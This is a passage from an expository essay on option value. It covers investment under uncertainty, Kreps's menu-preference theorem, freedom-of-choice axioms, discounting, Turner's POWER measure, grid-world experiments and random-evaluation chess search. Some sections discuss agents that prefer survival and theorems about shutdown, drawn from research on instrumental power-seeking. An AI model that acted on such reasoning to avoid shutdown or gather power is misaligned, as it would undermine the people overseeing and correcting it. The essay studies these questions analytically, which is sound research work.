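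An agent that cannot wait can sometimes choose a more flexible way to act. Siddiqui describes a power company whose customers need another 100 megawatts every year. It can build a 200-megawatt coal plant for $180 million, or 100-megawatt oil plants for $100 million each. Coal is cheaper to run, at $19 million a year per 100 megawatts against $20 million for oil. If these costs never change, meeting two years' growth in demand costs $579 million with coal and $611 million with oil, in present value.

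Then suppose that after a year the running cost of oil will change to either $30 million or $10 million. The company can build one oil plant now and choose its second plant once it knows the new cost. This plan costs $555 million on average, less than either fixed plan, even though oil is the more expensive fuel at today's prices. Building the smaller plant keeps the choice open, while doing nothing would have left customers without power.

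Climate policy is harder because both action and delay can have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter explains that people often argue for postponing emission cuts until the science improves, because money spent on the cuts cannot be recovered. But warming continues in the meantime, and it may also be irreversible. A government that waits can still spend its money elsewhere, but it may lose the option of a cooler climate.

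Neither set of futures contains the other here, so we need to know which lost options the agent would have wanted to use, how likely that was, and how much they would have been worth. We can calculate this for the factory. The OECD chapter notes that catastrophic climate events may have no known probabilities, although waiting can still be useful if it provides better information about them.

### Do people act on option value?

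Canadian copper mines provide some evidence from real firms. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* calculates the value of the mines' options to expand capacity, uses it to work out the copper prices that should trigger an expansion, and compares those prices with the mines' actual investments. The theory explains both the timing and the size of the investments well. An earlier version of the paper reports a test that rejects the ordinary net present value rule.

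This is good evidence that the mines waited for higher prices than the ordinary rule requires, but weaker evidence that their managers were thinking about options. Suppose a widget firm can borrow at 10% but, out of habit or caution, evaluates every project at 15%. It follows the ordinary rule and ignores what it might learn by waiting. It calculates that building now would lose 67, so it does not build. Next year it builds if the price is 300 and not if it is 100. A firm that understood the value of waiting would do the same at 10%, so we could not tell the two apart by observing when they build.

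Researchers can use surveys to ask directly about the value of learning. The OECD chapter describes a study by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) of 158 people's willingness to pay for cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The researchers estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to the improvement now instead of waiting a year to learn more about its value to them. This "commitment cost" came to more than 75% of the average total they were willing to pay. The figure is large, but the sample was small, and survey respondents do not have to live with the decision.

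There is less evidence about governments, and the studies mostly estimate how much option value should matter to them, not whether they act on it. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified conserving more forest than if the value had been known. But this effect mattered considerably less than other factors, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world and how fast forest land will gain value as it becomes scarcer.

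## Choosing a menu today and a dish tomorrow: whose uncertainty makes options valuable

The owner of the widget factory wants profit and is unsure only about prices. People are often also unsure what they will want in the future. Someone who books a restaurant several months ahead doesn't know whether she will feel like steak or salad that night, so she may prefer a restaurant that serves both, although she will eat only one.

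In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), the economist David Kreps studied an agent who first chooses a *menu*, which is a set of items, and later picks one item from it. He asked what an observer who sees only how she ranks the menus can infer about the tastes she expects to have.

### Kreps's theorem

Kreps assumed that the number of items is finite, that the agent ranks all menus consistently, and that adding items never makes a menu worse. His last condition is that if adding some items doesn't improve a menu, adding them still doesn't improve it after the menu has grown in other ways. This rules out a diner who sees no point in adding trout to a menu of steak but would add it if the menu also had salmon, because she thinks a menu should have two kinds of fish or none. She will eat only one dish, so if she would never choose trout over steak, having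 salmon on the menu can't make trout useful.

He proved that any ranking of this kind fits the formula

V(A) = the sum over tastes s of μ(s) × (the highest u_s(x) among the items x on menu A).

Here u_s(x) is the utility of item x if her taste turns out to be s, and μ(s) is the weight of that taste, which we can read as its probability. She ranks menus as if she will learn her taste after choosing a menu and then order the dish she likes best from it.

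The theorem derives the diner's possible future tastes from her preferences over menus instead of assuming them. If she knew what she would want, a menu with both steak and salad would be exactly as good to her as the better dish alone. So if she strictly prefers having both to having either one, she must think that she might want steak and might want salad.

For example, suppose she will be in the mood for steak with probability 0.6 and for salad with probability 0.4.

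| Menu | Best dish in a steak mood | Best dish in a salad mood | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Salad only | 4 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 8.8 |

The second dish is worth 2 to her. This is a quasi-option value, as in the dam example, with her mood in place of the valley's value.

### What a ranking of menus leaves open

Now suppose both moods have probability 0.5, but steak is worth 12 and salad 4.8 in a steak mood, and steak is worth 1.6 and salad 5.6 in a salad mood. The three menus are still worth 6.8, 5.2 and 8.8, because we multiplied the utilities in each mood by its old probability divided by its new one, which cancels the change in probability. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that the same rescaling works for any probabilities. We therefore can't tell from her ranking of menus whether she expects a mild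 craving often or a strong one rarely.

Even the set of possible tastes is uncertain. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider someone who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. This ranking meets all of Kreps's conditions, so it must fit his formula, and with three dishes it does so in more than one way. She might have three possible tastes, each of which gives 2 to a different favourite and 1 to the other two dishes. Adding up the three tastes, menus of one, two and three dishes are then worth 4, 5 and 6. Or she might have these tastes, which never involve a tie:

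| | Steak | Salad | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First taste | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second taste | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Third taste | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The menus are now worth 3, 5 and 6, which gives the same ranking.

Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by allowing menus to include lotteries. Suppose a menu offers steak or a coin toss between salad and soup, and we add a coin toss between steak and salad. With the first set of tastes, the addition leaves the menu's value at 5. With the second set, it raises the value from 4.5 to 5, because someone with the second taste in that set prefers the new coin toss to anything else on the menu. We can therefore tell the two sets apart by asking whether she wants the extra lottery.

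They proved that this works in general. If the agent will maximise expected utility whatever her taste turns out to be, her ranking of menus of lotteries determines which tastes she considers possible. Besides consistency and continuity, the main condition is that she is indifferent to also being allowed to toss a coin between the items on her menu. They did not require larger menus to be better, so the method also covers people who fear temptation. In a 2007 corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman, Rustichini and Sarver showed that two of the paper's three versions of the formula needed stronger axioms, and supplied them.

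The probabilities remain unknown even with lotteries. Economists normally infer someone's beliefs from bets on a prize she values equally whatever happens, but here the value of each dish has to vary with her mood. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding something she values equally in every mood, such as money.

Sadowski instead lets the menu depend on public news. In his example, a retailer signs a contract that may let it choose later between a large and a small order, depending on whether consumer confidence is high or low. Suppose the retailer expects high demand with probability 2/3 if confidence is high and 1/3 if it is low. If we rescale its two probabilities by factors r and t, they must still add up to 1 after either kind of news:

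(2/3)r + (1/3)t = 1 and (1/3)r + (2/3)t = 1.

The only solution is r = t = 1, so its choices between contracts are enough to identify its beliefs. If confidence were unrelated to demand, the two equations would be identical and those choices would not be enough.

A more direct method is to watch what people order. In the restaurant example, the two versions gave the menus the same values, but one predicts that the diner will order steak on 60% of evenings and the other predicts 50%. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, prove that combining menu rankings with later choices identifies both the probabilities and the utilities, provided that the agent predicts her own choices correctly. They also show how to check this condition by testing whether she sometimes orders every dish that improves a menu, and whether every dish she sometimes orders, except because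 of a tie, improves the menu.

### The chooser's uncertainty and the observer's

Kreps's formula has the same form as the average in the definition of POWER. If we replace the dishes with the visit distributions an agent can produce, and the tastes with reward functions, the value of the menu becomes the average optimal value over reward functions. Tarsney's random agents also have utility functions drawn from a distribution. But Kreps's diner is uncertain about what she herself will want, whereas the agents in the counting theorems know what they want and only an observer is uncertain about it.

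Suppose the restaurant with both dishes charges extra, which lowers a diner's utility by 1 unit. A steakhouse and a salad bar nearby don't charge extra.

| Who chooses | Steakhouse | Salad bar | Both dishes, with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diner unsure of her mood | 6.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| A diner certain to want steak | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| A diner certain to want salad | 2 | 7 | 6 |

The unsure diner pays for the larger menu. In a town where 60% of people are certain to want steak and 40% are certain to want salad, an observer who meets a random resident calculates the same averages as the unsure diner, 6.8, 5.2 and 7.8. But no resident goes to the restaurant with both dishes, because each can get the dish they want more cheaply elsewhere.

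This does not contradict the theorems about what most agents choose, because those theorems count agents who each pursue a known goal. Without the extra charge, every resident would be at least as happy at the restaurant with both dishes as anywhere else. But we cannot infer from the observer's average that any resident would pay for variety.

The observer's uncertainty does make options valuable if the observer chooses the menu. A host who books dinner for a random resident is in the situation described in the first row of the table and should choose the restaurant with both dishes. The value of options depends on the uncertainty of the person who picks the menu, even if someone else will eat the meal.

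### An agent with nothing left to learn

If only one taste is possible, Kreps's sum has one term and a menu is worth only as much as its best item. An agent that is sure of both its goal and the outcome of each action therefore gets no option value from its menu. It keeps the options its plan uses and would give up the rest for any payment, however small.

The pixel agent is in this position. It knows its utility function and can predict every screen. Flipping pixel 2 first keeps an enormous number of histories reachable, but the agent wants only the best one. If some other first move led to that history and nothing else, the agent would like that move just as much. Under almost every relabelling, the agent prefers to survive because its favourite history is one it can reach by surviving, not because it values the others.

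A diner who is almost certain to want steak gains almost nothing from having salad on the menu too. If she will want salad with probability p, adding it to a menu of steak is worth 5p to her, since salad is worth 5 more than steak in that mood. At p = 1%, that is only 0.05. If the larger menu costs 1 more, she should pay for it only if p is between 20% and about 83%. Above that range, she does better at the salad bar.

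An agent can be certain of its goal and still value options if it is uncertain about the world. Maria knew how much she liked the beach in the rain, but did not know whether it would rain. Kreps's formula also applies to her if s stands for the weather. We cannot tell from a diner's ranking of menus alone whether she is unsure about her appetite or about the freshness of the fish.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who receives it before choosing and then makes the best use of it. The theorem follows from the basic inequality, because information enlarges the set of strategies the agent can follow.

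Suppose the diner has booked a restaurant with both dishes. If she must order in advance, she has two strategies, steak or salad. If she can order after learning her mood, she has four, because she can choose a dish for each of the two moods. In two of these four, she orders the same dish in either mood, which she could have done in advance. More generally, with n dishes and m possible pieces of news, she has nᵐ strategies, and in n of them she orders the same dish whatever the news.

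| Menu | Orders in advance | Orders after learning her mood |
|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Steak and salad | 6.8 | 8.8 |

The second dish and the information are valuable only together. With one dish, she has nothing to decide, and with two dishes but no information, she orders steak anyway.

Unreliable information can't hurt her either, although it may be useless. Suppose that when she orders in advance, a friend predicts her mood and is right 80% of the time, whichever mood it will be. If she follows the prediction, she gets 7.68 on average, so the prediction is worth 0.88 to her. If the friend is right only 60% of the time, she should order steak whatever the friend predicts, and the prediction is worth nothing. The prediction helps only if the friend is right more than about 64% of the time.

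Like the basic inequality, Good's theorem holds only relative to the agent's own beliefs before the news arrives. A diner who relies too much on a friend who predicts poorly may therefore do worse than a diner with no friend to ask.

### Options valued for their own sake

So far, an option has been worth something only because the agent might use it. Many writers on freedom think options can matter even when they go unused. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a graduate called Jill whose favourite career is civil engineering. The usual economic calculation gives the same value to a world where she can choose among many careers and one where only engineering is open to her, since she becomes an engineer in both. Foster examines the view, developed mainly by the economist Amartya Sen, that she has more freedom in the first world and that this matters even though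 her career is the same.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, gave three axioms for comparing how much freedom menus offer. All menus with one item offer the same freedom, because they offer no choice. A menu with two items offers strictly more freedom than either item alone. Adding the same new item to two menus, or removing an item they share, doesn't change how they compare.

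These axioms allow only one ranking of menus, by number of items. Steak alone and salad alone offer equal freedom, so adding soup to both gives two menus that are also equally ranked. Similar steps show that all menus of the same length offer equal freedom. A menu of steak and salad offers more than steak alone, so adding soup to both shows that three dishes offer more than two. The same step extends to longer menus.

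The axioms wrongly give trivial variants as much weight as real alternatives. Suppose one menu offers only steak on a white plate and another offers only salad. By the first axiom, they give the diner equal freedom. By the third, they remain equal if we add steak on a blue plate to both, even though the first menu still offers only steak and the second now offers steak or salad.

Foster asks which axiom makes us rank menus by counting their items. If adding a second item need not increase freedom but may leave it unchanged, the only new possibility is that all menus offer equal freedom. If we also drop the requirement that removing a shared item preserves the comparison, we can count items up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. In every case, menus with the same number of items still offer equal freedom. Foster therefore concludes that the first axiom is crucial. He finds it reasonable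 if we know only that the items are different, but hard to defend if we know what the person prefers.

Kreps's formula handles the plates better. If the diner is indifferent to their color in every mood, the second steak never raises the highest utility on the menu, so it adds nothing. But the formula can also reduce to counting. Suppose the utilities of all items are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n items is then worth n/(n+1) on average, so longer menus are always better and menus of equal length are equally good. Foster notes that Kenneth Arrow's method, which ranks menus by the expected utility of the best item, can likewise reduce to counting when every possible order of preference is equally likely.

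Counting options can therefore measure their usefulness to someone who has no idea what they will want. It treats plates and dishes alike because such a person might turn out to care as much about the plate as about the food. The relabelling arguments make the same assumption about goals, and the sheep-counting states of Dreamland play the same role in them as the colored plates do here.

Foster also describes a way to rank menus without probabilities. One menu offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, under every preference the person might turn out to have, its best item is at least as good as the other's. His example is Kamala, who on some nights wants films with many dance scenes and few fights, and on other nights the reverse. Her two moods rank any two films in opposite orders, but a menu with her favorite film for each mood still offers more effective freedom than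 one with two films from the middle of both rankings.

If only one preference is possible, this ranking compares menus by their best items. If every preference is possible, it ranks one menu at least as high as another only when the first contains everything on the second, the same restriction as in the basic inequality. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and the ranking then depends on which preferences we consider possible. Comparing menus this way seems better than comparing them by length, although it leaves many pairs unranked.

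A preference for longer menus doesn't show that someone values options for their own sake. Klaus Nehring, in the working paper *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, allows that such a preference may come either from uncertainty about future tastes or from valuing freedom itself. Ahn and Sarver's condition offers a partial test. If someone pays for a restaurant that serves salad but never orders the salad, she may value having the choice, or she may have overestimated how often she would want it. If she keeps paying after years of ordering steak, a mistake becomes less likely, but she may still be keeping the salad available for a rare occasion that has not yet come.

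## A slow path to many options: discounting

The diner gets the longer menu as soon as she sits down, but many options take time to reach. Someone who could start work tomorrow in a family shop might instead train for ten years without pay and then choose among nine careers. Whether the wider choice is worth the wait depends on how quickly rewards lose value to that person with delay.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't turn back. The first door leads immediately to a room that gives reward x at every step forever. The second leads to a corridor that takes d steps to walk and gives no reward. At its end, the agent can enter any one of n rooms and stay there. The rewards of all the rooms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and M is the highest reward among the n rooms.

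The first door is worth x + γx + γ²x + …, which is x/(1 − γ). The second gives a series of the same kind that starts d steps later, so it is worth γᵈM/(1 − γ). The agent should therefore take the second door if

x < γᵈM.

Because x is uniform, the probability that it is below any number between 0 and 1 is that number itself. For a given M, the probability is γᵈM. The average of M is n/(n+1), as in the railway example, so

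share of reward functions that favour the second door = γᵈ × n/(n+1).

The table gives this share for a corridor of ten steps.

| γ | 1 room | 9 rooms | 99 rooms | Limit as rooms are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 45.2% | 81.4% | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.95 | 29.9% | 53.9% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| 0.94 | 26.9% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| 0.90 | 17.4% | 31.4% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

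With nine rooms, a majority favours the second door only if γ¹⁰ is above 5/9, so γ must be above about 0.943. If each step is a year, this corresponds to an interest rate below about 6%.

Adding rooms lowers the threshold, but never as far as the d-th root of 1/2, because n/(n+1) is always below 1 and the share is therefore always below γᵈ. If γ is at or below that limit, no number of rooms is enough for a majority. For ten steps the limit is about 0.933, and the number of rooms needed rises steeply just above it, from 13 at γ = 0.94 to 47 at 0.935 and 97 at 0.934. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight in 69 steps, so a majority is impossible for a corridor of that length or longer, however many rooms it leads to.

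The switching point depends on the reward function. If x is 0.6 and M is 0.9, the agent should take the second door when γ is above the tenth root of 2/3, about 0.960. If x is higher than M, it should never take the second door. Turner and colleagues prove that in any finite Markov decision process, the optimal policies for a fixed reward function change only finitely many times as γ goes from 0 to 1.

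### Bounded and unbounded rewards

The ceiling exists because no room can give a reward above 1. After the delay, the best room behind the second door is worth at most γᵈ, however many rooms there are, so any agent whose x is above γᵈ should take the first door.

Now suppose that rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no upper limit. Write c for γᵈ. The probability that x exceeds cM is the average of e^(−cM). The best of n exponential rewards has the same distribution as a sum of n independent exponential variables with means 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. The share of reward functions that favour the first door is therefore

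1/(1 + c) × 2/(2 + c) × … × n/(n + c).

For every c above zero, this product approaches zero as n grows. For any positive γ, the second door is better under nearly all reward functions if there are enough rooms.

The number of rooms needed can be very large, though. For a corridor of ten steps, a majority needs five rooms at γ = 0.9, about 390 at γ = 0.8, and about 10³⁰⁸ at γ = 0.5. With uniform rewards, no number of rooms was enough at γ = 0.9.

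Even when rewards are bounded, the share can stay above half. Suppose each room is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. With nine rooms behind the second door, that door is strictly better under about 55% of reward functions, the first is better under 10%, and the two are equally good under the rest. This holds for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because an agent loses nothing by waiting when the first room is worthless. The threshold of 0.943 depends on the uniform distribution, under which the first room is rarely close to worthless.

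### Why the theorem still holds

The theorem about copies in the two-room environment holds for every discount factor, yet most impatient agents here reject the side with more rooms. The results are compatible because the rooms behind the second door come d steps later, so that door does not offer a copy of what the first door offers. Maria's detour through town A was not a copy of the direct path for the same reason.

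Adding an equally long corridor behind the first door restores the symmetry. Each side is then worth γᵈ times what it would be worth without a corridor, so the factor cancels and the share is n/(n+1) for every positive γ. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries this theorem needs "hard-to-satisfy".

The model also fixes the corridor's rewards at zero, the lowest possible value, whereas the theorem's relabellings shuffle rewards among all states. Suppose we draw the rewards of the d corridor cells from the same uniform distribution. The share that favours the second door becomes

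(1 − γᵈ)/2 + γᵈ × n/(n+1),

which is above one half whenever there are at least two rooms and γ is positive. For ten steps, nine rooms and γ = 0.9, it is 64% instead of 31%. A delay with ordinary rewards along the way only dilutes the advantage of having more rooms. It takes an unrewarding delay to reverse it.

Even so, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds for each individual reward function. For example, a function might give 0 to one state and 1 to all the others. If the 0 falls on the single room, the second door is better. If it falls on any of the ten corridor cells, the first door is better. If it falls anywhere else, the doors are equally good. So ten relabellings of this function favour the first door and one favours the second.

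The discount factor alone doesn't determine what an agent will do, because different rewards can make up for impatience. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, we can construct a second reward function that makes the same policies optimal at the second discount factor as the original does at the first.

For example, suppose the corridor has one step, the single room gives 0.5 and the best of the other rooms gives 0.8. An agent with γ = 0.9 should take the second door, and one with γ = 0.1 should take the first. But if we change the rewards to 4.5 for the single room, 6.4 for the corridor and 7.2 for the best room (and adjust the others in the same way), the agent with γ = 0.1 should take the second door too, because it now gets most of the benefit in the corridor. The shares in the table therefore apply only if impatient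 agents have the same range of goals as patient ones.

### No patience and complete patience

At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so an agent has no reason to enter an unrewarding corridor. In the two-room environment with independent uniform rewards, the left entrance, the right entrance and shutdown are then equally likely to be the best first move. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that going right is favoured at least as often as going left. The stronger version, which rules out a tie in general, requires γ to be strictly between 0 and 1.

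Turner shows in his thesis that when actions have deterministic results and rewards are independent and identically distributed, POWER at γ = 0 depends only on the number of possible next states. With uniform rewards and k next states, POWER is k/(k+1).

Which of two states has more POWER can therefore depend on γ. Suppose state A leads directly to three rooms where the agent can stay, while state B leads only to a junction, which leads to nine such rooms. POWER at A is 3/4 for every γ. At B it is (1 − γ)/2 + 0.9γ, because the agent first spends a step at the junction. B overtakes A when γ rises above 0.625.

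At γ = 1, delay carries no penalty. Turner proves that if an agent can stay where it is, no other action can be expected to increase its POWER, because the present state already offers every option the next one would. An agent with a definite goal will usually give up some POWER on purpose, as when it reaches the end of the corridor and settles in one room. Turner compares this to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it.

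Some of the theorems about shutdown apply only to agents that care about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent is indifferent between the two doors if x equals M, but an agent with γ just below 1 still prefers the first, because its reward arrives sooner. Turner proves that the two kinds of agent differ in this way only for a negligible set of reward functions. But how close γ must be to 1 for them to make the same choice depends on the goal. If x is 0.90 and M is 0.91, a corridor of ten steps is worth walking only if γ is above about 0.9989.

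### Moves the agent can undo

A patient agent has less reason to worry about where it stands if it can always go back. Turner and colleagues prove that if all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ).

The bound holds because an agent in the state with less POWER can move to the other state, receive a reward of at least b, and then do whatever it could have done from there. The POWER of the first state is therefore at least (1 − γ)b plus γ times the POWER of the other. Since POWER can't exceed c, the difference is at most (c − b)(1 − γ). If the trip takes up to k steps each way, repeating the argument gives a bound of (c − b)(1 − γᵏ).

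With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, one reversible step can change POWER by at most 0.01, and ten steps by less than 0.1. At γ = 0.5, the limit for a single step is 0.5, which rules out very little.

In the left room of the two-room environment, L1 has more POWER than L2 because the agent can stay at L1. The difference is 1/6 at γ = 0 but less than 0.001 at γ = 0.99, since the agent can always move between L1 and L2. The difference in POWER between the right room and shutdown is 1/6 at every γ, because the agent can't move from either one to the other. A very patient agent that wants to keep its options open should therefore focus mainly on moves it can't reverse.

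The same reasoning applies to a single goal. If the room behind the first door had an exit back to the start, an agent that entered it by mistake would lose only the steps it took to return. Without an exit, the agent could never reach the other rooms.

Turner uses this difference in his work on limiting the side effects of AI systems. His method, attainable utility preservation, reduces an agent's reward when an action changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. With rewards between 0 and 1, his measure of this change is below 1 for a step the agent can reverse in one move. For an irreversible step, the general limit is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The method can therefore discourage lasting changes without heavily penalising ordinary movement. It penalises both gains and losses in POWER.

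### POWER in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, examined how POWER changes with an agent's patience in grid worlds, which are mazes made of square cells. At each step, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring open cell. Harris drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, calculated the best policy for each set of rewards, and used the results to estimate every cell's POWER.

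On an open three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. The centre has more neighbours, and every cell is within two steps of it, while opposite corners are four steps apart.

In a larger maze, the pattern depended on the discount factor. At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and roughly the same at all cells of the same type. This closely matches the result for γ = 0, where POWER is 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a three-way junction, because these cells have two, three and four possible next cells, counting the option to stay.

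Harris then compared two junctions with the same number of exits. From one, the far corner of the maze was at least ten steps away, while from the other, every cell was within seven steps. An agent with γ = 0.01 had about the same POWER at both. At γ = 0.99, POWER was highest at a few cells near the middle of the maze, so the more central junction had more of it. Harris found the same change on an irregular grid of 220 cells, and wrote that instrumental value concentrates in fewer, more central places as agents plan further ahead.

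This describes where POWER is highest, not how much an agent gains by being there. Harris notes that the comparison is relative and that the colours in each frame of the animated map cover only the range of values in that frame. Every move in the maze is reversible, so the bound applies. At γ = 0.99, no cell's POWER can be more than about 0.07 below the central junction's, since the agent can reach the junction within seven steps. At γ = 0, a dead end is 0.13 below a three-way junction. A patient agent may therefore have a clearer favourite place in the maze and still lose less than an impatient one by being elsewhere.

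Harris also states that POWER always rises with the discount factor. This is true in these mazes, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in general. In the two-room environment, POWER at L1 falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because an agent that prefers L2 can reach it on the next step but can be there only every other step after that.

Harris thought the concentration of POWER might lead patient agents to compete for the same few places, although he found it hard to draw firm conclusions from experiments with one agent. The bound is another reason for caution, because an agent that can return to the centre whenever it likes has little need to occupy it. The centre would be worth much more if another agent could block the way back.

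People can't reverse their decisions as freely as an agent in a maze can retrace its steps. One reader asked Harris whether a baby would have more power than an adult by this definition, since every decision in a finite life rules something out. Harris agreed, and suggested testing the idea by adding a death state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns. But POWER measures what an agent could obtain if it already knew the best way to use every option, so a baby's POWER includes the value of careers that the baby doesn't know how to pursue.

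## A chess program that scores positions at random: limited look-ahead

Even a perfectly patient agent has no reason to keep a distant option open if it doesn't know the option exists. The agents in the earlier models could work out everything each first move made possible. Chess branches too quickly for that, so a chess program looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are.

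The standard way to do this is *minimax*. The program searches every sequence of moves up to a fixed depth, measured in plies (single moves by one player). It scores each final position, for instance by counting the pieces on each side, and then works backwards. It picks the highest score on its own turns and assumes the opponent will pick the lowest. Suppose it looks two plies ahead and has two possible moves. The first allows replies that score 0.9 and 0.2, and the second allows replies that score 0.5 and 0.4. The first move is therefore worth 0.2 and the second 0.4, so the program plays the second.

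In *Random Evaluations in Chess*, Beal and Smith (1994) replaced these scores with random numbers. At depth one, the program sees only the positions right after its own moves. Each is equally likely to get the highest number, so the program plays at random. Although the numbers are meaningless, Beal and Smith found that the program's strength rose rapidly with search depth.

### The matches

Searching deeper helps a program find checkmates even without random scores, so Beal and Smith had the opposing program search to the same depth. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, this control program also recognised finished games, but it scored all other positions as zero and chose randomly between tied moves. The experimenters ignored the rules on repeated positions and on fifty moves without progress. They decided the rare games that reached 200 moves by counting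 material.

The wiki reports that a program searching five plies ahead won all 100 games against a random player. The wording doesn't make clear whether this program scored positions at random or was the control. If it was the control, we would learn little from the result, because a program that can find checkmate five plies ahead should beat one that can't.

The later runs are clearer. In these, both programs scored positions mainly by counting material, and one added a random number worth less than a pawn. At depth five, the program with the random numbers scored 63% against the other. When the programs also followed any remaining captures to their end before counting, the one with the random numbers scored 97%. Without this step, the search can stop in the middle of an exchange, for example just after a queen takes a defended pawn, and the count is then wrong by much more than a pawn.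 This is probably why the random numbers helped less in the first case.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty and named this phenomenon the Beal effect, makes a much stronger claim in the forum thread *Questions for the Stockfish team*. Posting as bob, he says that Crafty with random scores plays above 2,000 Elo, the level of a strong club player, and still reaches 1,800 without its search refinements. Daniel Shawul, another programmer in the thread, suspected that Crafty's strength came from the order in which it examines moves. When he changed the order, the program played a terrible game on his first try, though he said he might have made a mistake. The released version that Hyatt described also kept 1% of Crafty's ordinary evaluation, so its scores were not purely random. Hyatt says that removing this part makes no difference, but the only source given for his ratings is his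 own posts in a forum argument.

### Why random scores favour some moves

A chess program that scores positions at random and looks two plies ahead tends to prefer moves that leave its opponent fewer replies. It assumes the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, and the lowest of many random scores is usually lower than the lowest of a few. Suppose one move leaves the opponent 10 replies and another leaves 30. Each of the 40 resulting positions is equally likely to have the lowest score, so there is a 3/4 chance that the lowest score follows the move with 30 replies and the program chooses the other move.

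A restrictive move is usually one of many legal moves. If 29 moves each leave the opponent 30 replies and one leaves 10, the program picks the restrictive move about 29% of the time, compared with 3% if it played at random. If the restrictive move is a check with only one legal reply, the program picks it about 88% of the time.

At depth two, the program ignores its own later moves. It is as likely to play a check that loses the queen as any other check that leaves the opponent the same number of replies. At depth three, the program also chooses the highest score after each reply, so it does better when it has many moves to choose from.

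Suppose move A leaves the opponent 10 replies, and the program has 15 moves after each of them. Move B leaves 30 replies, each followed by 30 moves. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, A is worth more than x with probability (1 − x¹⁵)¹⁰, because each of the 10 replies must leave the program at least one position that scores above x. For B the probability is (1 − x³⁰)³⁰.

| Depth of search | What the program takes into account | How often it prefers A to B |
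|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither side's later choices | 50% |
| 2 | 10 replies against 30 | 75% |
| 3 | Also 15 moves of its own against 30 | 25% |

Looking one ply further reverses the preference, although nothing about the game has changed.

In *An Answer* (Kaindl and Beal, 1994), a short exchange of letters, Beal stressed that random scoring differs from counting the available moves at the end of the search, because random scores reflect the number of moves at every depth. He suspected that random scores might do better than such a count in very deep searches, but had not tested this.

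The program restricts its opponent because minimax assumes that the opponent tries to reach the position with the lowest random score. A real opponent doesn't know these scores. If the program instead assumed random replies and averaged their scores, then given one move that allows 10 replies and another that allows 30, it would choose each equally often.

### What Levene and Fenner proved

Mark Levene and Trevor Fenner looked for a mathematical explanation in *A partial analysis of minimaxing game trees with random leaf values* (1995). They showed that if a chess move is better the more it restricts the opponent, a program that scores positions at random plays better when it searches to depth two than to depth one. They only conjectured that something similar holds at greater depths.

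Their later paper, *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values* (Levene and Fenner, 2001), covers searches of any depth. One move *dominates* another if, at every later turn within the search, it leaves the opponent no more choices than the other does and the program no fewer. They proved that a program with random scores is at least as likely to choose a dominating move as the move it dominates, and more likely if the numbers of choices differ at any of those turns. In a search of depth three, a move that leaves 10 replies, each followed by 30 moves, dominates one that leaves 30 replies, each followed by 15 moves. The program chooses the first over the second about 98% of the time.

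The proof assumes that after a given first move, all positions at the same depth have the same number of continuations. This is false in chess, where one reply may capture a queen and another may not. Levene and Fenner defend the assumption as an approximation that averages out such differences.

Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A restricts both sides more. The theorem doesn't apply to such pairs. Levene and Fenner give an example in which the result depends on how many different scores are possible. One move leaves the opponent two replies, each allowing three moves, while the other leaves one reply, allowing two moves. The first move is slightly more likely to come out best if the only possible scores are 1 and 2, but the second is more likely to if there are three or more. With continuous scores, the program picks the second move 55% of the time.

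They left open how to measure mobility in general, but conjectured that the right measure is related to a product of the program's numbers of choices divided by a similar product of the opponent's. In their example, the simplest such ratios are 3/2 for the first move and 2 for the second, which agrees with the program's preference on any fine scale. But for A and B the ratios are 15/10 and 30/30, which favours A, while the program prefers B three times out of four, so the plain ratio can't be a complete measure of mobility.

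Levene and Fenner also asked when deeper search makes the program stronger. It does not always help, since a move that dominates at one depth may not dominate at the next, and a good move can lose ground before it regains it. Their theorem assumes that every move is either good or bad, and that deeper search reveals far more choices for the program after good moves and far more for the opponent after bad ones. If the scores are also fine-grained enough and the search goes at least two plies deeper, the deeper program wins more than half of the games that are not drawn. They could not show whether one extra ply is enough.

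These results explain why the program chooses moves that give it mobility. That such moves tend to win is an assumption in both papers.

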